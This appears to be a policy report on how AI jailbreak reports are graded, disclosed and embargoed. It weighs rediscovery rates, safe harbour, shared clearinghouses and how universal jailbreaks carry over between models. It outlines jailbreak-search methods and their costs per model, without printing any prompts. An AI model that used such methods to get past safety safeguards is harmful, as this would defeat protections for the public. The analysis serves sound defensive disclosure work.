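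When a jailbreak is graded against existing tools, its grade falls as rival models improve, even if it helps an attacker just as much as before. If several companies released models with equally dangerous skills and equally weak safeguards, each could say that its own jailbreaks added little. Google's 2023 bounty rules similarly excluded harmful uses that were "already possible with other tools" (Google, 2023). Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools is a sensible way to rank the day's reports, but it is less useful for deciding whether AI models as a group have become too easy to misuse.

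### How publication changes the grade

A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted person is keeping it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its level even though the model has not changed.

If Tanager helped with hacking, its discoverability score would reach the maximum once the group published the paper or the code, because readers could learn the technique from either. Withholding the code would lower only the score for ease of weaponization, and would lower it less if an AI agent could rebuild the program quickly.

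It makes sense for a company to treat a public jailbreak as more urgent, but the rule also means that researchers who report privately and stay silent lower the grade of their own finding, and perhaps its place in the company's queue. A publication deadline has the opposite effect because it puts more pressure on the company as the date approaches. The draft also gives little guidance on how to score a simple trick that only one careful person has reported. The finder's silence suggests a score of zero, but someone else may discover the trick by chance tomorrow, and Anthropic would then count it as practically public.

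### Who does the grading

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. These companies know the subject and have data that outsiders lack. They also make or sell AI models, and a high grade for a jailbreak of one of those models is worse for them than a low one, because it brings bad publicity and, since June, might lead to government involvement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing.

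The rule against lowering a total prevents interference only at the last step. Assigning the four scores takes most of the judgement, especially deciding whether other tools can already do the same thing. A company that wanted a low grade could be generous in judging what those tools can do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want more checks on its use. They say a company should publish its rubric in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it, and let an independent expert hear appeals. If the company overrules the expert, a senior executive should have to approve the decision, and the company should report the number of such decisions publicly. They would also extend common grading beyond hacking to weapons and other severe harms, which the draft does not cover.

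According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI was working with other companies by September on a common severity rating for jailbreaks, and it has a team that responds to new findings around the clock. Anthropic is setting up a similar team. A shared scale would be most useful if the companies also agreed how soon to act at each level. So far Anthropic has said only that it will start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe class.

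### Legal risk for the researcher and the company

Testing for harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use, so reporting a jailbreak can mean admitting a breach. Software companies address this with safe harbour, a promise not to sue, ban or report people who test in good faith. The promise normally covers the flaws that a company's reporting programme accepts. Most companies exclude jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the promise may then not clearly protect someone who reports one.

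The HackerOne record for an older Anthropic programme, now closed, lists the site's standard safe harbour as applying but leaves a separate entry for AI safe harbour blank. A blank entry is not a refusal, and Anthropic has since moved its reports to another programme, but a cautious researcher might still want a written promise of AI safe harbour.

The Copyright Office's 2024 conclusion about the DMCA removed one possible ground for a lawsuit, but a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of its terms of service. A safe harbour for jailbreak research would have to protect researchers from both. It would also need limits, since a criminal could claim to be testing in good faith. Requiring researchers to report promptly and keep harmful answers private would make a false claim harder to sustain.

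Companies face legal risk too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid recording its models' dangers because the record could later help victims prove negligence. If a company acknowledges a report and someone then uses the jailbreak to hurt people, the acknowledgement is evidence that the company knew. This could explain why some reports go unanswered, but so could a small team receiving more reports than it can handle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that any company ignored a report because of legal risk.

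Liability worries the industry. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but backed away from it after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill. A narrower law could protect companies that acknowledge a jailbreak report and fix the flaw promptly, so that reading reports would no longer carry more legal risk than ignoring them.

### Bodies that serve more than one company

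A jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs to be reported to all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about jailbreaks, which could get a warning to the largest developers quickly. However, the arrangement is between companies, so an outside researcher still needs one of them to accept the report first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish figures on how much members use the arrangement, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether they share much.

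Maple and colleagues consulted industry partners and other interested groups before deciding what to publish from MLCommons' 2026 jailbreak benchmark. They withheld the attacks but released the overall results, which regulators and customers can use without seeing any working prompts. Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% on ordinary harmful prompts to about 19% under attack.

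The benchmark uses only known kinds of jailbreak, so it isn't a place to report new ones. Its contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, so the consultation doesn't remove the companies' influence over what the public learns.

FLARE-AI comes closer to a shared inbox. Researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released it in July 2026 as an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, the software disclosure centre. CERT/CC is independent of the AI companies and already knows how to handle flaws that affect many vendors, but it can't make a company reply. FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and if a company ignores jailbreaks, a report sent through the tool may get no further than Barton-Cooper's email did.

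President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for the federal clearinghouse. Anthropic has promised to take part, but describes it as a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that makes a model find such vulnerabilities is related, but it is unclear whether the clearinghouse would accept a report of one. A jailbreak for biological weapons fits its purpose even less well.

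Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade reports against a single rubric with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the problem. After that, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from company contributions, and release statistics on how long each model took to fix.

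A shared body that received and graded jailbreak reports would let the Tanager group report once and reach all three companies. Companies would also no longer grade reports about their own products. But if the body depended on AI companies for its bounties, it might hesitate to embarrass them. It would also hold a large collection of jailbreaks that still worked, which thieves and foreign intelligence services would want.

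The duty to notify the government at the same time might be the hardest part for companies to accept. After June 2026, a company could fear that officials would order a model offline before its engineers had finished reading the report. A common severity scale would help only if the government also agreed to use it. Without that agreement, companies may prefer bounties that keep reports confidential, and researchers who want to publish will have to decide how long to wait.

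## How much time an embargo on a jailbreak can buy

An embargo on a jailbreak protects people if the company fixes the weakness before someone else finds it and the fix holds. Waiting ninety days achieves little if a criminal finds the jailbreak in the second week or a small change gets it past the patch. The ninety-day deadline comes from the practice of disclosing ordinary software flaws, and jailbreaks may behave differently.

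### The chance of rediscovery

Suppose outsiders independently find a share p of known flaws each year, at a steady rate. A flaw then stays undiscovered by others for one year with probability 1 − p, and for t years with probability (1 − p)^t. The chance that someone rediscovers it within t years is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^t

Two studies from 2017 estimate p for software. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed more than 200 exploits from a private group for the RAND Corporation, dating from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws behind these exploits. Schneier (2017), in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, reports a higher figure from his work with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris. In their set of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% within a year.

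The table applies the formula to both estimates. The last row is an invented jailbreak that has a 50% chance of rediscovery each month.

| Assumed rate | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year | Time until rediscovery is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% | About 12 years |
| 20% a year (top of the range in Schneier) | 1.8% | 5.4% | 20% | About 3 years |
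| 50% a month (invented) | 50% | 87.5% | Over 99.9% | One month |

At either software rate, a researcher can wait ninety days with little risk that someone else will find the flaw, but should expect someone else to find the invented jailbreak well before that deadline.

Real flaws don't follow the formula exactly, because the rate isn't steady. When Ablon and Bogart measured 90-day periods directly, the median was 0.87%, somewhat below the 1.4% in the table. But for Android, Google's phone software, other people found 13.9% of the flaws within 60 days and 20% within 90 days. The 90-day figure is nearly four times what the formula gives for a 20% annual rate. By 120 days the figure had risen only to just above 21%, so the first weeks of an embargo can be the riskiest. Perhaps several researchers were looking at the same new feature or had started using the same new tool.

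The two studies also counted different things. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers and public bug hunters look for different flaws and use different methods, which would keep the overlap low. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and told nobody, a group that includes most criminals and spies. Both figures are therefore probably too low for judging the risk from attackers.

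A fast fix helps even when rediscovery is quick. Anthropic took 18 days after the government's order to announce a classifier against the reported Fable 5 technique. If a jailbreak has a 50% chance of being rediscovered each month, there is about a two-in-three chance that nobody else finds it within 18 days, compared with a one-in-eight chance over 90 days.

### An attacker needs only one that works

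The formula gives the chance that someone finds the same flaw again, but an attacker could use a different one. Ablon and Bogart note that a low rediscovery rate in software may mean that flaws are very hard to find, or that there are so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. If there are many, fixing one or keeping it secret protects users only modestly.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how common universal jailbreaks are in four hosted models. The researchers work with FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs. In June and July 2026 they took 67 simple techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and made 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one or more of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

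| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, so an embargo on any single jailbreak would hardly have slowed an attacker who could run such a search. For that model, even 50% may be too low an estimate of the monthly chance that someone finds a working jailbreak. More combinations may also have worked than the table shows, because the automated scoring missed about a quarter of the successful responses in a sample that people checked.

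The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), anyone could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a web search. Combining and testing them on a large scale takes more work. Keeping the toolkit private therefore probably delays attackers more than withholding any one jailbreak found with it.

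The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mean that simple, fixed attacks failed. Timm and colleagues left out methods that keep adjusting an attack to the model's responses, which take more resources but work better against strong defences. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, some within hours. The security company Penligent reports this, citing OpenAI's safety document for the model. OpenAI blocked those attacks before release, so FAR.AI tested a model that experts had already helped to repair.

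Skilled testers are also taking longer to find jailbreaks. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it needed about 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

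Several hours is a big improvement for the company but much shorter than a ninety-day embargo, so how quickly an outsider finds such a jailbreak depends mostly on how many people with similar skills are trying. Fable 5 seems even harder to jailbreak, since testers spent thousands of hours on it before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If someone finds one, it will probably resemble the software flaws in the first two rows of the rediscovery table more than the invented jailbreak in the third.

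### How long a fix lasts

Companies can block a particular prompt quickly, but new versions of it may still work. Timm and colleagues expected widely shared prompts to work poorly if copied word for word, because companies patch them, so they wrote a new version of each prompt based on the same idea. Many of the new versions worked. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks on GPT-5.6 that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Anthropic also accepts that ordinary software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

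A new model can resist jailbreaks better in one area without improving in others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many as before or more. A researcher could reasonably call a jailbreak they had reported fixed if it was for biological weapons, but not if it was for hacking.

OpenAI reruns earlier jailbreaks on new models to check that they still fail. These regression tests help stop old problems from returning, but they can't show that an unseen variant will fail too. OpenAI also reports that, on its own set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, and separate classifiers may catch some of the requests they accept. But OpenAI chose the tests, and an attacker who can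 try many times may need only one success.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, so ninety days is too short to build those layers from nothing. It is long enough for a company to block a reported technique and perhaps its close variants. A company that already has the layers can add a new classifier within weeks, but the Fable 5 fix also blocked harmless requests more often, and this side effect limits how broad each new rule can be.

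Unlike users of ordinary software, users of a hosted model have no patch to install, so the researcher doesn't need the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing one. Outsiders also can't compare the old and new versions of a classifier's code to work out what changed. If a jailbreak works on only one hosted model, the researcher therefore has little reason to keep the method secret for long after the provider deploys a fix that holds.

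### Jailbreaks that work on several models

A fix at one company doesn't protect another company's users. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attacks built on open-weight models could work on commercial chatbots. An interview in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes attacks carrying over from small open-weight models to leading commercial systems, though the summary gives no rate.

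Carry-over is easier to measure in models that researchers build themselves. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 25 collections of training data, with three models trained separately on each. The three differed only in their random seed, a number that sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. The researchers then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in two different orders, for a total of 150 small models. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each, 20 times per prompt.

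Two models that shared their original training run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation fell to 0.811 for models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The most effective of 91 reusable attack patterns was the same for both models in only 27% of these different-seed pairs.

A jailbreak can still be useful to an attacker on a new model without being the best one for it. Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on another trained on the same data with a different random seed. The prompts worked only about 7% less often, and changing the training data as well made little further difference. An attacker might therefore have to try a few strong jailbreaks on a new model, but would rarely have to develop new ones.

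These models were much smaller than commercial ones, and they had the same design, very similar safety training and no outside filters. Companies' products differ much more. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques helped against both Grok and Gemini in most areas, while others helped in one case and had no effect in another. The small-model results are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on how much jailbreaks carry over between well-defended products, and a better guide to open-weight models running without filters.

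An embargo is more valuable but harder to keep when a jailbreak carries over to other companies' models. Suppose the jailbreak in Tanager, the imaginary attack repository, works on three companies' models, and the companies need 18, 45 and 90 days to block it. If there is a 50% chance each month that someone else finds the jailbreak, the first company has about a 66% chance of blocking it before that happens, the second 35% and the third 12.5%. Publishing after the first fix would expose the other two companies' users, but waiting for the slowest company gives others more time to find the jailbreak. The group should at least tell all three companies on the same day, so that none of them starts late.

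### What publishing the code adds

Someone who knows about a software flaw still has to write an exploit for it. The developers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to do this. They finished nearly a third of their exploits within a week and 71% within a month, though one took 955 days. Publishing a flaw without the exploit therefore delays attackers with these skills by about three weeks. It delays amateurs longer, and they may never manage to write one, so published code probably helps less skilled attackers most.

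It is harder to tell how many extra attacks a published exploit causes. Serious flaws in popular products attract researchers who write public exploits and criminals who would have attacked anyway, so attacks may rise after publication for reasons unrelated to the code. Attackers may also have started before publication, as they had with Microsoft's Exchange flaws in 2021. A fair test would compare similar flaws with and without public exploits, and count attacks on each before and after publication.

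The equivalent delay for jailbreaks varies even more. It ranges from about half an hour, for the attacks that Fang and colleagues' AI agents rebuilt, to several weeks for the hardest ones.

Evidence of misuse shows that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but it reveals little about where they get them. The Boko Haram training that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention was reportedly meant to help members repair weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Timm and colleagues describe lone attackers who planned shootings or bombings with AI models, and governments that used models for hacking. Some of these people may not have needed a jailbreak. None of the accounts links an attack to code that a researcher published, so they are better evidence for keeping a powerful new jailbreak private than for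 blaming existing repositories.

### Where waiting helps least and most

An embargo can't protect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but it may help a little. It gives businesses that run the model for customers time to add a filter, and the developer time to train the next version differently. If the same attack works on hosted models, the researcher may have another reason to wait. In that case the embargo should last as long as the companies hosting those models need, and the researcher shouldn't extend it in the hope of protecting downloaded copies.

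An embargo is also of little use once a technique is public, because anyone who looks can find it. The company should still be told if an old technique works on its new model. For a new combination of public techniques, the value of an embargo depends on how hard a working combination is to find. On Grok 4.5, an attacker with suitable tools could find one for less than the price of a meal for two. On a model that resists thousands of such combinations, the one that succeeds is valuable and worth keeping quiet.

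Delay works best for a universal jailbreak that took a lot of skilled work to develop and targets a hosted model. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that got past safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Human testers had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's defence and found only one fully successful attack. UK AISI took months to develop its method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. Once the software existed, each run cost only a few hundred dollars.

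Publishing that code would have let others run the attack for a modest sum, without months of expert work. UK AISI told both companies before publication and left out the code, the attack text and some details of the method. Both companies built defences against the attack. UK AISI's accounts were also exempt from bans, whereas an outsider's repeated attempts would probably have got an ordinary account closed.

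Even here, the fix may be incomplete, as UK AISI warned that better classifiers alone might not stop the method. It advised companies to also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and a company might need more than ninety days to build such monitoring. A longer embargo on the code would be reasonable because few outsiders could reproduce the attack, but this doesn't justify hiding the attack's existence.

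### Secrecy and neglect

Critics of embargoes object that a company has less reason to fix a flaw the public doesn't know about. AI companies' permanent non-disclosure agreements lend this objection some support. Meanwhile, users of the model remain exposed without knowing it.

This objection is most serious when rediscovery is likely. By the rediscovery formula, a 50% chance each month grows to more than 98% after six months. An agreement that still forbids publication by then hides the jailbreak from customers and regulators, but probably not from attackers. At RAND's software rate, the chance after six months is only about 3%, so secrecy would still keep most attackers out. The company has no excuse for leaving the flaw open in either case, but the low rate gives it time to finish a careful repair.

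A company that insists on permanent silence may receive fewer reports and learn about some jailbreaks only when criminals use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to Anthropic's own warning that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate and well-paid way to report it. Some researchers refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements. One person who works in the field wrote in an online discussion of OpenAI's biology bounty that such an agreement "is a lot to ask".

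The limited embargo that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would put the company back under deadline pressure without releasing the prompts. When the embargo ends, the public should learn which model has the weakness, what kind of harm it allows and how long the company has known. The code can stay private until a lasting fix is in place, or permanently if it would still be dangerous even then.

Timm and colleagues published their results in much this way. They named the models and counted the jailbreaks but removed the details of those that worked. The companies received the full version before publication, and governments, leading developers and established security researchers can ask for it. The public ranking probably reveals more to customers than to criminals, because an attacker who gets a refusal from one chatbot can easily try three others, though it does show attackers which models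 are weakest.

A fixed deadline also needs an exception, like Project Zero's, for jailbreaks that criminals are already using. With a hosted model, the evidence of misuse is usually in the company's records, which the researcher can't see. So an embargo agreement should require the company to tell the researcher promptly if it finds someone else using the jailbreak.
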